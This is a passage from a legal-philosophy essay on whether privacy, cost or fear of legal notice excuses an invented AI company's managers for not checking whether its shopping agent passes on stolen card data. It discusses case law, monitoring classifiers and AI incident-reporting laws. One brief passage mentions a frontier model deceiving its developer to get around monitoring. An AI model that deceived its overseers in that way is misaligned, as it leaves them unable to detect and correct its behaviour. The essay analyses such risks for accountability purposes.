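This calculation favors the company too much because it assumes that staff must read every flagged session every day. They could instead read 200 chosen at random, of which about nine would be offending sessions. The chance of finding none is less than 1 in 10,000. If those nine helped engineers find and repair the fault, the company would have invaded the privacy of about 190 innocent people once, to stop losses of $36.5 million a year.

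### The encrypted music service

The leading case against the privacy excuse is *In re Aimster*, which the Seventh Circuit decided in 2003. John Deep ran Aimster, a file-sharing service with an estimated two to three million users, who mainly swapped popular music. Users listed the files they were willing to share. When someone requested a song, Aimster's server found an online user's computer that had a copy and instructed it to send the file. The songs never passed through the server, and Aimster's software encrypted everything users sent each other. When record companies sued, Deep argued that the encryption prevented him from knowing which songs people were copying, and that he therefore lacked the knowledge required for contributory infringement.

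Posner (2003), writing for the court in *In re Aimster*, held that wilful blindness is knowledge, in copyright law as in the law generally. He compared Deep with a drug trafficker who sometimes stayed away from deliveries, and sometimes pretended to be busy under the hood of his car, so that he could deny knowing about them. Deep must have strongly suspected that many, and maybe all, of his users were infringing copyright, and he could not escape liability by using encryption to avoid confirming it.

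Posner called privacy "a social benefit though also a source of social costs", and accepted that a company offering encrypted messaging is not liable merely because some customers use it to break the law. But he held that if a file-sharing service has substantial infringing uses, its provider must show that it would be disproportionately costly to eliminate or greatly reduce them. Deep had produced no evidence that encryption "effective against the service provider itself" added important value.

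That phrase separates two interests that are easily confused in a privacy promise. Users plainly benefit from keeping hackers and other strangers out of their messages. Posner expected the provider to show with evidence whether users also gain much from keeping the provider out. Someone who asks a chatbot about an illness or a divorce may well gain a lot. The gain is less obvious for someone using an agent to book flights, since the airline and the bank will see most of the details anyway.

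Deep was also an unusually bad defendant. Aimster's tutorial used only copyrighted music in its examples of file sharing. For $4.95 a month, users could join a club that offered the 40 most popular songs, which were always under copyright. Deep did not prove that anyone had ever used Aimster lawfully, whereas the invented company's agent behaves lawfully in 19,999 sessions out of 20,000. The Seventh Circuit was also reviewing a preliminary injunction, so it decided only that the record companies were likely to win at trial.

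### What is left after Cox

Deep's blindness met the knowledge requirement, and the court could then hold his failure to limit infringement against him. After *Cox*, the second part of this reasoning no longer holds, at least in copyright law, because knowing about infringement and doing nothing is no longer enough for contributory liability. The law firm Morgan Lewis, in *SCOTUS Limits Contributory Copyright Liability for Internet Service Providers* (2026), says the ruling upends decades of lower-court decisions based on knowledge. Band (2026), in *Cox v. Sony*, argues that those courts had been wrong since *Grokster*, a 2005 case about file-sharing software in which the Supreme Court had already required intent to foster infringement. If so, this part of *Aimster* was out of date within two years.

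Deep would probably still lose today, because companies that induce infringement are still liable under *Cox*, and Posner had described the tutorial as an invitation to infringe. Refusing to look may also help prove intent. According to Ochoa, the Court in *Grokster* relied partly on the companies' failure to develop filters, but cautioned that this would not have been enough on its own.

Some lower courts are already reading *Cox* narrowly. Six days after the ruling, a federal judge in California let a photographer continue his suit against Twitter, which had allegedly ignored his requests to take down 111 copyrighted works. Frankfurt Kurnit's *How Courts Are Starting to Apply Cox* (2026) reads the decision as establishing, at least provisionally, that *Cox* does not protect wilful blindness to specific infringement. But if the photographer's account is right, Twitter had the information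 and failed to act on it, rather than avoiding it. The decision is also weak evidence of where the law is going. Goldman (2026), in *Will Lower Courts Find Ways Around Cox v. Sony?*, is sure that the judge had written most of the opinion before the Supreme Court ruled, and he finds her attempt to distinguish *Cox* unconvincing because the provider in *Cox* had also received many notices.

*Cox* limits liability only for other people's copyright infringement, so it matters less to the invented company than it would to another music service. It also does not overturn Posner's view that willful blindness can count as knowledge. A prosecutor could still cite *Aimster* to argue that a company cannot rely on the general value of privacy, and must show how users benefit when the company itself is kept from looking.

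### Microsoft and the Israeli military

Microsoft's 2025 statements about the Israeli military are a real example of a company refusing to read customers' content but investigating by other means. Media reports had alleged that the military was using Microsoft's cloud and AI services to target civilians in Gaza. Microsoft (2025) responded that it had interviewed dozens of employees, assessed documents and hired an outside firm, and had so far found no evidence that anyone had used those services to target or harm people there. It added that it had no "visibility" into how customers use its software on their own servers, which is an inability to look rather than a refusal.

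On 6 August 2025, *The Guardian* reported that an Israeli military unit was using Azure, Microsoft's cloud service, to store recordings of phone calls from mass surveillance of civilians in Gaza and the West Bank. Microsoft's terms of service prohibit this, and the company opened a second review. This time it declined to look at its customer's content, although it could have looked, or at least treated looking as a choice. In *Update on ongoing Microsoft review*, Smith (2025), the company's president, told employees that "we do not access our customers' content in this type of investigation" and gave customers' privacy rights as the reason.

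The reviewers instead examined Microsoft's own financial statements, internal documents, emails and messages. They found evidence supporting parts of the newspaper's report, including information about the Israeli defence ministry's use of AI services and of Azure storage in the Netherlands. Microsoft then disabled some of the ministry's subscriptions. According to Adelson's Hebrew news report *אחרי הסערה סביב צה"ל ו-8200* (2026), Microsoft announced in June 2026 that it would introduce stricter human rights checks on its dealings with security bodies worldwide, and new channels for employees to report concerns.

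Microsoft therefore kept its promise and still learned enough to act. But Smith acknowledged that *The Guardian*'s sources had information that Microsoft could not access because of its privacy commitments. Without those sources, the company might have gone on relying on its first review, which had found nothing. Business records can also show how much a customer stores, and where, without showing whether the files are recordings of civilians' calls.

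The promise also protected only the customers' privacy. Smith cited privacy as a fundamental right to justify both the refusal to read customers' content and the ban on mass surveillance. If the newspaper was right, the files contained the private conversations of people who had no contract with Microsoft and could not invoke its promise. The invented company has a similar problem, because its agent passes on the payment data of people who also have an interest in privacy.

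### When did the company make the promise?

A company that promised its users privacy before it suspected anything cannot have done so to avoid confirming a suspicion. Its users may have relied on the promise, and breaking it would wrong them. Managers who first mention privacy after an engineer proposes a check have a weaker excuse, because they have made no promise that would prevent the check. Their excuse is even weaker if the company's terms already let staff review sessions for fraud.

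It matters when the company first suspected wrongdoing, which may be before its service opens. John Deep built encryption into Aimster's software, and Judge Posner concluded that he did so to avoid knowing what its users were doing, hoping this would give him a legal defence. An early promise of privacy is therefore good evidence of an honest reason only if the company suspected no particular wrongdoing when it made the promise.

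Even an honest promise becomes a weaker excuse over time, because the agent keeps starting new sessions. Once managers have read the complaints, they can tell users that staff may review a small sample of future sessions to investigate payment fraud. The old sessions stay private, and anyone who objects can stop using the agent. If managers keep offering new users the same promise for months, they are choosing it again, knowing about the complaints.

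A promise not to read sessions also leaves the company free to stop the agent. Managers who think that reading would be wrong can switch off the agent's payment tool until engineers have found the fault. Hellman's defence lawyer has less freedom, since she can't drop her client's testimony just because she doubts it. Protecting users' privacy isn't a reason to keep the tool on, though the company may have other good reasons, such as the convenience of millions of customers.

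### AI services that the operator cannot read

Some companies go further and design their AI services so that the company itself cannot read the conversations. Apple announced Private Cloud Compute in 2024 for requests too demanding for a phone. The phone encrypts each request and sends it to servers designed to delete it after answering and to prevent even Apple's administrators from seeing it. Confer, a chatbot from Moxie Marlinspike, who created the encrypted messaging app Signal, applies a similar idea to ordinary conversations. Its model runs inside a sealed part of the server's hardware, and the user's device checks which software is running there before sending anything.

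Such an operator has no workable way to inspect, so it isn't refusing to. Like the courier without a key, it can be criticized mainly for what it suspected when it chose the design. Posner's question also applies here, but the operator can answer it better than Deep could, because keeping the operator out is much of what users of these services want. A company that moved its shopping agent to such a system just after receiving the complaints would look far more like Aimster.

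Some checks are still possible when a conversation is sealed. A classifier can run inside the sealed system or on the user's device and block a suspicious payment without telling anyone. The operator would learn nothing about a particular user but could still prevent some of the harm.

### Learning from conversations without reading them

A developer that does hold transcripts can analyse them without having staff read them. Anthropic's Clio, which Alex Tamkin and colleagues introduced in 2024, works in four steps:

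1. A model summarises each conversation, with instructions to leave out identifying details.
2. Another program converts the summaries into lists of numbers, so that similar summaries get similar numbers, and sorts them into groups.
3. The system discards groups that contain too few users or conversations.
4. A model writes a title and description for each remaining group, and a further check looks for private details that have slipped through.

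Analysts can then see that many people ask for help with tax forms, for example, without seeing what any of them wrote. Clio also helped Anthropic find a network of accounts producing spam to manipulate search engines, although no conversation looked like a violation on its own.

For a 2025 study of how people use ChatGPT, OpenAI had automated classifiers label a large sample of messages, so the researchers did not read them. The same year, researchers at Google proposed Urania, which adds differential privacy, a mathematical limit on how much the output can depend on any one conversation. Urania's guarantee holds even if a summary contains something it should not, whereas Clio relies largely on models following their instructions to protect privacy.

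With differential privacy, a company can add random noise to a count of sessions before releasing it, so that nobody can tell whether a given person's session is included. At a common setting, and if each user contributes at most one session, the published number will be within 3 of the true count about 95 percent of the time. An error of that size would make little difference to a total of 500.

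These methods are weakest at finding rare wrongdoing. A random sample of 100,000 of the company's sessions would contain only about five offending ones, and a system that discards small groups would probably discard them. If the company analysed all 10 million, the offending sessions might still be scattered among ordinary purchases, because a summary such as "the user bought headphones" does not show that the card was stolen.

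Counting the classifier's flags may protect users' privacy, but the company can't tell from the total whether the agent is passing on stolen data unless it knows the classifier's error rate very precisely. If the classifier wrongly flags 1 in 1,000 innocent sessions, the company would expect about 10,495 flags on a day with 500 thefts. If the rate were 1.05 in 1,000, it would expect 10,500 flags on a day with no thefts at all. Someone has to check some of the flags against reliable evidence.

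The company could gather that evidence without reading private sessions at random. It could compare flagged payments with the refunds that banks demand when cardholders report fraud. It could also ask users who complained for permission to read their sessions, or test the agent on invented shopping tasks with fake card numbers. An investigation can still leave out the obvious step of asking people. When Microsoft announced the results of its first review, Fortune reported that the company did not answer whether it or the outside firm had consulted the Israeli military.

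### Does a gentler method defeat the excuse?

A reason not to read people's messages is not automatically a reason to reject a check that leaves them unread, such as the comparison with bank refunds. Managers who reject that comparison cannot justify doing so by saying that users would object to strangers reading their sessions. They need another reason, or an argument that this check would also harm users.

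There is a privacy argument against some automated checks. A user may have understood "nobody will read your sessions" as a promise that the company would not examine them at all, and a program that searches for wrongdoing can make people cautious about what they type. Volokh's warning about the government also applies, since a record of which users a classifier flagged is sensitive even if no employee has opened a transcript. These concerns are serious when a developer searches every conversation for every kind of crime, but much weaker when it checks whether its own agent used the right card. The agent has already processed the session to make the purchase, and the company can delete the individual flags once it has counted them.

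A more difficult objection is that managers may learn from the gentler methods only what they already believe, that some sessions each day pass on stolen data. On this view, they could get specific knowledge only by reading sessions, and privacy still excuses them from doing that. The objection has some force if the law treats each transfer as a separate crime. But managers can act responsibly without knowing which sessions pass on stolen data. They could use a reliable estimate to decide whether to switch off the payment tool, and engineers might learn what to repair by running tests with fake cards.

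Because gentler methods are available, privacy does not excuse a company that refuses to investigate at all. The excuse keeps much of its force for a company that has tried those methods and still will not read every flagged session. If they fail to explain the thefts, the case for reading 200 sessions becomes strong, but the case for reading 10,500 a day would be much weaker. Managers may worry that each check will lead to demands for a more intrusive one, as Volokh's history of background checks suggests. That worry is a reason to stop once they know enough to repair the fault, but it does not excuse a refusal to start.

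### The verdicts on the company

In the first case, the managers refuse to let anyone read sessions but accept the less intrusive checks, which confirm the thefts, and they then leave the agent running unchanged. If the offence is defined as a course of conduct, protecting privacy can't excuse them, because they know the agent is stealing. If each transfer is a separate offence, they still don't know which sessions involve theft, and their reason for not reading them could matter.

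The theories differ more about managers who refuse every check and cite their promise to protect users' privacy. Under the unrestricted equal-culpability thesis, these managers are as blameworthy as managers who know what their models do, and the promise makes no difference.

Privacy carries more weight under Sarch's restricted thesis, because the law clearly recognises it, as section 2258A(f) shows, whereas the law may not recognise Patty's wish to keep the peace with her son. Refusing to have staff read thousands of innocent sessions a day would therefore be a minor breach of the duty to inquire, or no breach. Refusing to compare payments with bank refunds is much harder to defend, because it protects very little of users' privacy while the thefts go on. For that refusal, the managers could be as culpable as if they knew about the thefts.

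Yaffe's model gives a similar result. Managers who give up something to protect innocent users do not show the same disregard for others as the courier who refuses a check with no downside. But if the check barely affects users, the managers show the same disregard as the courier. On Luban's and Michaels's tests, protecting privacy could reduce the managers' blame indirectly. Managers who care enough about users to give up useful information might well have stopped the agent if they had known what it was doing. If so, they are less blameworthy than managers who knew.

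Husak and Callender would acquit the managers of the knowledge offence if privacy was their only actual reason. They would have to acquit even managers who wrongly believed that comparing payment records would break the promise, because such managers are not trying to avoid blame or liability. A jury would also need a way to tell them from managers who are pretending, but that is a separate problem.

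Hellman's test gives nearly the opposite answer. It would not excuse managers who refused less intrusive checks, even if they sincerely cared about privacy, because they had no good reason to choose not to know. But if the only available check had been to read every flagged session, the test might excuse even managers who cared nothing for their users' privacy, provided the intrusion outweighed the benefit.

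Wieland thinks we should compare the managers with others who know about the thefts and have equally bad motives. Managers who knew about the thefts would presumably keep the agent running for revenue or customers' convenience. It is hard to imagine them doing so to protect users' privacy, because by then they would have nothing left to avoid reading. Since Wieland considers the motive behind the whole course of conduct, privacy improves the managers' position only a little.

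On the lesser-offence view, the result depends on how a legislature writes the offence. Sincere managers would also escape conviction under Husak and Callender's own statute. Under a statute without a motive requirement, they would be guilty of failing to take reasonable steps, and privacy would help decide which steps were reasonable. Privacy would excuse a company for refusing to read 10,500 sessions a day, but not for refusing to look at its own payment records.

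Robbins would treat the refusal as recklessness and have a court ask whether the managers were justified in running the agent despite the risk. Their promise to protect users' privacy does not justify it, because they could have kept the promise and still switched off the payment tool.

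## Does saving compute and staff costs excuse a refusal?

Managers who never promised their users privacy might turn down the engineer's proposal because checking costs too much. That is a better reason for not reading every session, which can cost as much as the thefts do, than for not reading a random sample, which costs very little by comparison.

### The price of a sample

Suppose an automated reading of one session costs one cent. Reading all 10 million sessions would cost $100,000 a day, which is exactly what the 500 daily thefts cost at $200 each. If the company instead read 60,000 sessions chosen at random, it would expect to find three offending ones. The chance that the sample contains at least one is

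1 − (1 − 1/20,000)^60,000 ≈ 1 − e^−3 ≈ 95 percent,

and the readings would cost $600. The agent causes that much loss in under nine minutes.

Paying staff to review the flagged sessions would be inexpensive. The engineer's classifier wrongly flags 1 in 1,000 innocent sessions, so in the sample it would flag about 60 of them along with the three offending ones. If a reviewer costs $5 per session, reading all 63 adds $315, for a total of $915. Three examples may be too few for engineers to trace the fault, but a sample of 200,000 would contain about ten offending sessions and cost only about $3,000 to check.

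To cover every session, reviewers would have to read about 10,500 flagged sessions a day. That would bring the daily cost to roughly $152,000 and prevent at most $99,000 in thefts. The company can reasonably refuse to pay that every day. Refusing to pay it once would be harder to justify, since a single day of full coverage could lead engineers to the cause of losses worth $36.5 million a year. But the company doesn't need even one day of full coverage, because the sample would probably give engineers the same lead for a fiftieth of the price or less.

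Finding no thefts would also be useful. If the automated reader is reliable and finds none in 60,000 sessions, the managers can be about 95 percent confident that the true rate is below 1 in 20,000 and that the complaints overstated the problem.

### When the harm is harder to find

Cost becomes a better excuse as the harm becomes rarer. To have a 95 percent chance of finding at least one theft, the company has to read about three times the average number of sessions per theft. If thefts are ten times rarer, the sample costs ten times as much and the daily losses are a tenth as large.

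| Offending sessions | Sample needed | Cost at one cent each | Daily loss at $200 each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 20,000 | 60,000 | $600 | $100,000 |
| 1 in 200,000 | 600,000 | $6,000 | $10,000 |
| 1 in 2 million | 6 million | $60,000 | $1,000 |
| 1 in 20 million | 60 million | $600,000 | $100 |

At 1 in 2 million, the readings cost as much as two months of thefts, and a company could reasonably hesitate. At 1 in 20 million, they cost as much as sixteen years of thefts, and the expense fully excuses a refusal. It no longer does if the harm is grave. If each offending session did $2 million of damage instead of $200, even the rate in the last row would mean an average loss of $1 million a day.

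The check may also cost more per session. If no program could recognise the thefts and a person had to read all 60,000 sessions in the sample at $5 each, the check would cost $300,000, or three days' losses. That would still be worth paying once, though not every day, to find a fault that has lasted for weeks.

Classifier errors can raise the cost or make the result misleading. If the classifier wrongly flagged 1 in 20 innocent sessions, reviewers would have to read about 3,000 sessions, and the total cost would rise from $915 to about $15,600. Missed thefts are a minor problem if the classifier misses them at random, because the company can take a larger sample. But if it never recognises one kind of theft, a larger sample won't help, and a clean result would falsely reassure the managers.

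### What developers say monitoring costs

The one-cent reading is an assumption, but developers have published real figures, mostly as a share of the computing they already pay for. Anthropic's 2025 classifiers, which look for people trying to get help with chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, added 23 percent to that computing. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) acknowledge in *Constitutional Classifiers++* that this made the classifiers less practical to deploy.

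Their newer system starts with a probe, a very small classifier that reuses numbers the model computed while answering. Only conversations that look suspicious go on to a larger classifier. The system uses about a fortieth of the compute of an interim design, which needed about 50 percent more than the earlier generation. If the 23 percent figure holds for the earlier generation, the newer system's overhead is a little under 1 percent. It flagged 0.05 percent of real traffic.

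Google has a similar arrangement. According to *Exstill* (2026), a paper about a processor for AI models, Google's probe passes about 8 percent of traffic to a larger model, and the two together do better than the larger model alone at about a fiftieth of the cost. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) traces the idea to a 2001 system for detecting objects in images, whose first layer used little compute and rejected most of the negatives.

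*Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (Alfano, Stein and colleagues, 2026) describes a probe built at Reflection AI to detect hacking. With 64 people using the model at once, and an extra graphics processor to run the probe, output fell by 0.6 percent. The probe caught 93.1 percent of harmful passages, against 72.7 percent for a separate language model that read the text. Some monitoring requires more computing. *Exstill* reports that OpenAI watches for misaligned behaviour whenever outside customers' sessions with its Astra model involve tools, and that OpenAI describes the computing cost as significant.

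Suppose the invented company spends 10 cents on computing per session, or $1 million a day. At the 2025 overhead of 23 percent, monitoring everything would cost $230,000 a day, more than twice the losses from theft, but at 1 percent it would cost $10,000 a day. A refusal that was reasonable in 2025 may have become unreasonable within a year, and managers who rely on an old estimate should have to explain why they never updated it.

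Because computing is this cheap, staff could account for most of the cost. If the company flagged 0.05 percent of its sessions, reviewers would read 5,000 a day for $25,000. Alfano and colleagues set their probe to flag up to 5 percent of deliberately difficult harmless sessions. Ordinary shopping would presumably set off fewer false alarms, but at 5 percent the company would pay $2.5 million a day for 500,000 readings.

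The published systems also look for hacking and weapons, and a stolen card may be harder to recognise in a transcript. The company would have to train its own detector, and Reflection AI trained its detector on over a million labelled passages. A small developer might not be able to afford that, but it could still pay people to read a few hundred sessions that customers have complained about.

### From negligence to recklessness

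Learned Hand's formula compares the burden of a precaution with the loss it could be expected to prevent. Under this formula, refusing full coverage is not negligent, because full coverage costs $152,000 a day to prevent $99,000 in thefts. Now suppose that checking the sample has only a 1 in 10 chance of leading engineers to repair the fault a month sooner. A month of thefts costs $3 million, so the expected saving is $300,000. The managers would be negligent to refuse a check that costs $915, or even one that costs $15,600.

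A company can be negligent if it gets this sum wrong by one dollar, or if it never thought about the risk at all. Criminal recklessness also requires a conscious choice and a gross deviation from law-abiding conduct. If the cost of full coverage fell to $95,000 a day, refusing it would be negligent, because it would prevent $99,000 in thefts, but the refusal would hardly be a gross deviation. Refusing to spend $915 after weeks of complaints could be a gross deviation.

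The company can't excuse its refusal by arguing that the agent does more good than harm. If each session is worth even 10 cents to the customer, the agent does $1 million of good a day and $100,000 of harm. But a benefit can justify a risk only if the risk is needed to get it, and customers can have nearly all of this benefit without the thefts if the company looks for the fault.

At most, the formula shows that it was reasonable for the company not to look harder. It counts a dollar saved by the company the same as a dollar lost by a stranger, which is a sensible way to decide how much to spend on preventing accidents. But under the law of theft, a thief can't defend himself by proving that he valued the goods more than their owner did. A company that has confirmed the thefts therefore can't continue them merely because repairs would cost more than the victims lose.

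### The drug maker's better excuse

The best case for reducing the blame is Sarch's drug manufacturer, which is nearly justified in refusing to study a side effect because patients need the drug at once. Suppose the study would take a year, releasing the drug now would save 100 lives in that time, and the manufacturer thinks there is an even chance that the side effect would kill 220 patients. The expected toll is 110 deaths, so releasing the drug without the study is wrong, but by a margin of only ten lives. A manufacturer that knew the side effect was real would be sacrificing 220 people to save 100, a margin of 120 lives, and would show far less concern for its patients.

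The AI company's excuse is much weaker than the drug manufacturer's. The manufacturer has to choose between studying its drug and selling it this year, whereas the company can sample sessions while the agent keeps running. The manufacturer's refusal benefits patients, while the company's mainly benefits its owners. Even if the company passed the cost on to its customers, $915 spread over a day's sessions would add less than a hundredth of a cent to the price of each.

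A charity that runs a free medical chatbot on a fixed budget would have a better excuse. Suppose its staff suspect that the chatbot occasionally gives unlawful and dangerous advice about prescription drugs, and only doctors can tell which advice is dangerous. If paying the doctors meant turning away thousands of patients, refusing to hire them could be nearly justified, much like the manufacturer's refusal. The charity would still need to explain why it didn't hire one doctor for a week.

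### When the answer is almost free

At the other extreme are companies that could have had the answer in seconds. Perrier (2025), in *Operationalising Extended Cognition*, proposes to measure what a company knows by how quickly and reliably it could find out. Each available check gets a score,

score = (1 − error rate) / (1 + *T*/*τ*),

where *T* is the time the check takes and *τ* is a reference time that suits the context. The company's score for a fact is that of its best available check. Perrier would treat a company as wilfully blind if it is aware of a high probability that a fact is true, has a check that scores close to 1, and deliberately leaves it unrun.

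Suppose the sample takes an hour, has a 5 percent chance of missing the problem, and *τ* is one day. The score is 0.95 / (1 + 1/24), or about 0.91. A month-long audit with the same error rate would score 0.03. But if a court set *τ* at one hour, the sample's score would fall to about 0.48. So even with the formula, the court still has to decide how much effort it is fair to expect. But it must state its answer as a number, which the company could dispute with evidence.

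Perrier distinguishes refusing to look into a warning from keeping a poor detection system to save money, which helps developers who cite cost. In one example, a regulator warns a financial firm about payment patterns that suggest sanctions evasion. Searching the firm's records would take seconds, but a senior manager tells the compliance team to run no new searches until the next scheduled audit. Perrier regards this as evidence of wilful blindness. In another, a bank keeps an outdated system for detecting money laundering to save money, although it has the data and staff to build a better one. Perrier finds only constructive knowledge, meaning that the law treats the bank as knowing what it reasonably should have found out. This is closer to negligence, and a statute that requires actual knowledge or wilful blindness would not cover it.

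The invented company resembles the financial firm if it has stored its transcripts and the engineer's classifier is ready to run, but it resembles the bank if it saved money by never storing transcripts or building a classifier. That distinction is fair to a company that never suspected anything, but it gives a company with suspicions a reason to keep its systems poor. Perrier would count a persistent failure to invest as negligence, but that is little threat to a company facing a charge that requires proof of knowledge.

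### Would liability make the company check?

A company that had to pay for every theft would sample its models' activity without a criminal court ordering it to. Economists have studied who should bear such losses to encourage monitoring. In *Mitigating Generative AI Hallucinations*, De Chiara, Manna and Singh (2026) model an expert, such as a surgeon, who asks an AI system whether to go ahead with a risky procedure. The expert can pay to verify the answer, and the developer can pay to make the system more accurate, but only the developer knows how much it spends.

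Making the expert liable gives her the right incentive to verify, but it leaves the developer with no reason to improve the system, because in the model developers do so only when they are liable. De Chiara and colleagues conclude that the expert should be liable only if liability leads her to monitor and the monitoring is critical. Once the technology is accurate enough to do without monitoring, the developer should be liable instead.

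They also find that better technology can backfire by preventing supervision that would have been worthwhile. Supervision declines partly because a more reliable system leaves less expected harm to prevent. Suppose a procedure has an even chance of doing $100,000 of harm. If the system has sound information 80 percent of the time and otherwise guesses, a procedure it recommends still has a 10 percent chance of doing harm, for an expected harm of $10,000. If the 80 percent rises to 98 percent, the expected harm falls to $1,000. A $2,000 verification might be worth buying in the first case but can't be in the second.

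In the invented example, one company both builds the agent and runs it, so it can't leave the monitoring to a surgeon. If the company were liable for all the losses, sampling would clearly save it money. But people who lose $200 may never discover which company was responsible, and few would sue over it. If victims recovered 1 percent of their losses, the company would expect to pay only $1,000 a day. A $915 sample that led to a repair would still pay for itself within a day, but monitoring every session for $10,000 a day would not. A check can therefore lose the company money even when it costs much less than the losses it would prevent.

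### How the theories judge the cost-saver

Managers who skip a check only to save money would take the answer if somebody offered it free. Patty wanted not to know what was in her son's crate, as a means of keeping the peace, but these managers' ignorance is a side effect of skipping the check. This raises a problem for the equal-culpability thesis, which covers only people who stay ignorant deliberately. Sarch notes that most courts take "deliberately" to mean aiming to stay ignorant, while some suggest that knowing that one will stay ignorant is enough. He prefers the wider meaning.

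On the wider meaning of wilful blindness, the unrestricted thesis implies that managers who refuse a $915 sample are as culpable as managers who know about the thefts. Cost matters only in deciding whether a check was reasonably available, and daily coverage of every session arguably wasn't. On the narrower meaning, managers who refuse a check only to save money aren't wilfully blind, however cheap the check is. Sarch's additional rule for repeated reckless ignorance might still apply to them, for example if they turn down the same cheap check at every budget meeting.

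To apply Sarch's restricted thesis, we have to judge how serious the breach of the duty to inquire was. Refusing full coverage would be a minor breach or none, and the charity's refusal to hire a team of doctors might be a moderate one. Refusing to check the sample is a serious breach, because the managers give up almost nothing by checking and strangers lose $100,000 for every day the managers don't.

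In Yaffe's model, refusing a check raises the upper limit on *s*, the weight a person gives to other people's losses, by the cost of the check divided by the expected harm. If the managers are 90 percent sure of the thefts, the expected harm is $90,000 a day. A $915 check raises the limit by about 0.01 even if we count only one day's losses, so the cost explains almost none of their choice. Full coverage at $152,000 a day raises it by about 1.7, so managers who cared about strangers as much as themselves could refuse it.

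Luban and Michaels would look at the cost of the remedy rather than the cost of the check. If an engineer could have repaired the fault in an afternoon, managers who refused to look might well have stopped the thefts had they known, which would make them less culpable. If the only remedy was to give up the payment tool's revenue, managers who wouldn't spend $915 on the problem would probably have kept the tool running even if they had known.

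For Hellman, cost is a good reason to refuse full coverage but not to refuse the sample, whatever the managers were thinking. Wieland's comparison favours the managers less here than when they cited privacy, because those who know about the thefts and leave the agent running to save on repairs have the same motive as those who save on checking. The two groups are therefore about equally blameworthy. A firm close to bankruptcy might do better on his test if it would have paid for the check in an ordinary year.

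A lesser offence with no motive requirement fits developers who refuse an inspection to save money well, because a jury could consider the cost when deciding which steps were reasonable. Robbins would charge these developers with recklessness, and they would have to justify running the agent when a cheap check might have led to a repair.

Husak and Callender do not discuss saving money, but their account would clear managers who refused to inspect only for that reason, because those managers, like the lazy courier, were not trying to avoid blame or liability. This would hold even if the check cost one dollar. The managers would be reckless at most, so a court would have to acquit them of the invented offence, which requires knowledge. The proposed offence of failing to inspect would not cover them either. The result would change if the managers had counted possible fines and refunds among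 the costs of inspecting, because they would then have been trying to avoid liability as well as expense.

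## Is refusing in order to avoid legal notice worse?

The invented company could compare its agent's payments with bank refunds at little cost and without exposing anyone's messages. Its lawyer might still advise against it. If the comparison pointed to theft, the managers might have to tell a regulator, victims' lawyers could demand the figures in a lawsuit, and a prosecutor could use them to prove that later thefts were committed knowingly. Managers who reject the comparison for these reasons are avoiding legal notice. Most people would think worse of them than of managers who rejected it to protect users or save money.

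### What a developer must find before it has to report

Incident-reporting laws can give a developer a direct reason not to look for problems, because the reporting deadline usually starts when the developer learns of an incident. Under California's SB 53, for example, anyone who has trained a "frontier model", one that took more than 10^26 computing operations to train, must report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of "discovering" it (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025).

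New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, covers models of the same size and allows only 72 hours. Under *Section 1422* (New York State Senate, 2026), the 72 hours run from a "determination" that an incident has occurred, or from "learning facts sufficient to establish a reasonable belief" that one has.

The EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to report serious incidents. Under the European Commission's *Article 73*, a provider must report immediately once it has established that its system caused the incident, or that there is a "reasonable likelihood" that it did, and no later than 15 days after becoming aware of the incident. The Art of Service's *EU AI Act EUAI-Art.73* lists shorter limits of ten days where someone has died, and two days for a widespread infringement or a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. The European Commission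 expected Article 73 to apply from August 2026 (*Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents*, 2025). The doubts about when Article 72 took effect also apply to Article 73, since both are in the same chapter of the Act.

| Law | What starts the clock | Time to report |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53 (California) | "Discovering" a critical safety incident | 15 days |
| RAISE Act (New York) | A "determination", or facts supporting a "reasonable belief" | 72 hours |
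| Article 73 (EU) | Establishing a causal link or its "reasonable likelihood" | Immediately |
| Article 73 (EU) | Becoming aware of a serious incident | Usually 15 days at most |

In California, a developer with strong evidence of an incident could argue that it has not yet "discovered" the incident because its investigation is unfinished. New York's wording rules out this argument, because the facts the developer already has are enough to start the reporting period, even if it never makes a formal determination.

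But the developer must still have learned those facts. Suppose a complaint makes it 30 percent likely that an incident has occurred, and an hour reading the logs would show whether it had. The section doesn't define reasonable belief as a probability, but 30 percent is probably too low. Reading the logs could start the 72-hour deadline to report, so the developer can avoid that deadline by leaving them unread. The wording therefore applies to developers who have strong evidence but won't conclude that an incident occurred, but not to those who have weak evidence and won't collect more.

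A legislature could close the remaining gap by starting the reporting period when the developer should have found out. US rules on breaches of medical privacy already treat a breach as discovered on the first day that reasonable diligence would have revealed it. A California court might read "discovering" in a similar way. In 2010 the US Supreme Court held that "discovery" in a securities statute includes what a reasonably diligent plaintiff would have found. But that statute set a time limit for suing, and a court may hesitate to read a duty to investigate into a reporting rule.

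Article 73 also reduces the benefit of not looking. Where applicable, its 15-day reporting period starts when the deployer, the business using the system, becomes aware of the incident, so a provider gains no time by not looking if the deployer already knows.

These laws would hardly affect the invented company. Its shopping agent is probably not a high-risk system. Under SB 53, most "critical safety incidents" involve death, injury or catastrophic harm, and the threshold for financial harm is more than $1 billion in losses from a single incident. Theft by a model without meaningful human oversight can qualify, but at $100,000 a day the agent would need about 27 years to steal $1 billion, and thousands of small thefts may not count as one incident. Few developers also train models of the required size, and LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* counted only xAI and OpenAI as publicly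 known examples in January 2026.

A developer must report a frontier model that deceives it to get around its monitoring, even if nobody is injured. This duty applies if the deception happens outside a test designed to provoke it and materially increases catastrophic risk. Customers are unlikely to notice such deception, so a developer that doesn't inspect its models may never have to report any.

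SB 53 limits this way of avoiding reports. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must publish and follow a framework that covers how they identify critical safety incidents. A company that promised in its framework to monitor its models and then stopped would breach the framework, whether or not an incident had occurred. But each company writes its own framework, so it can promise less monitoring from the start.

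### The advice to Meta's researchers

The best-documented case of a technology company limiting research for legal reasons involves the social media company Meta. The District of Columbia sued Meta in 2023 under its consumer protection law, over harm to teenagers' mental health. Meta handed over four documents in which its researchers recounted lawyers' advice, then demanded them back as privileged. Attorney-client privilege normally keeps legal advice confidential, but it does not protect advice that a client uses to further a crime, a fraud or, in the District, some other kinds of serious misconduct. In *Order Granting the District's Opposed Motion for an Order Finding No Privilege* (2025), Judge Yvonne Williams applied this crime-fraud exception and ordered Meta to produce the documents.

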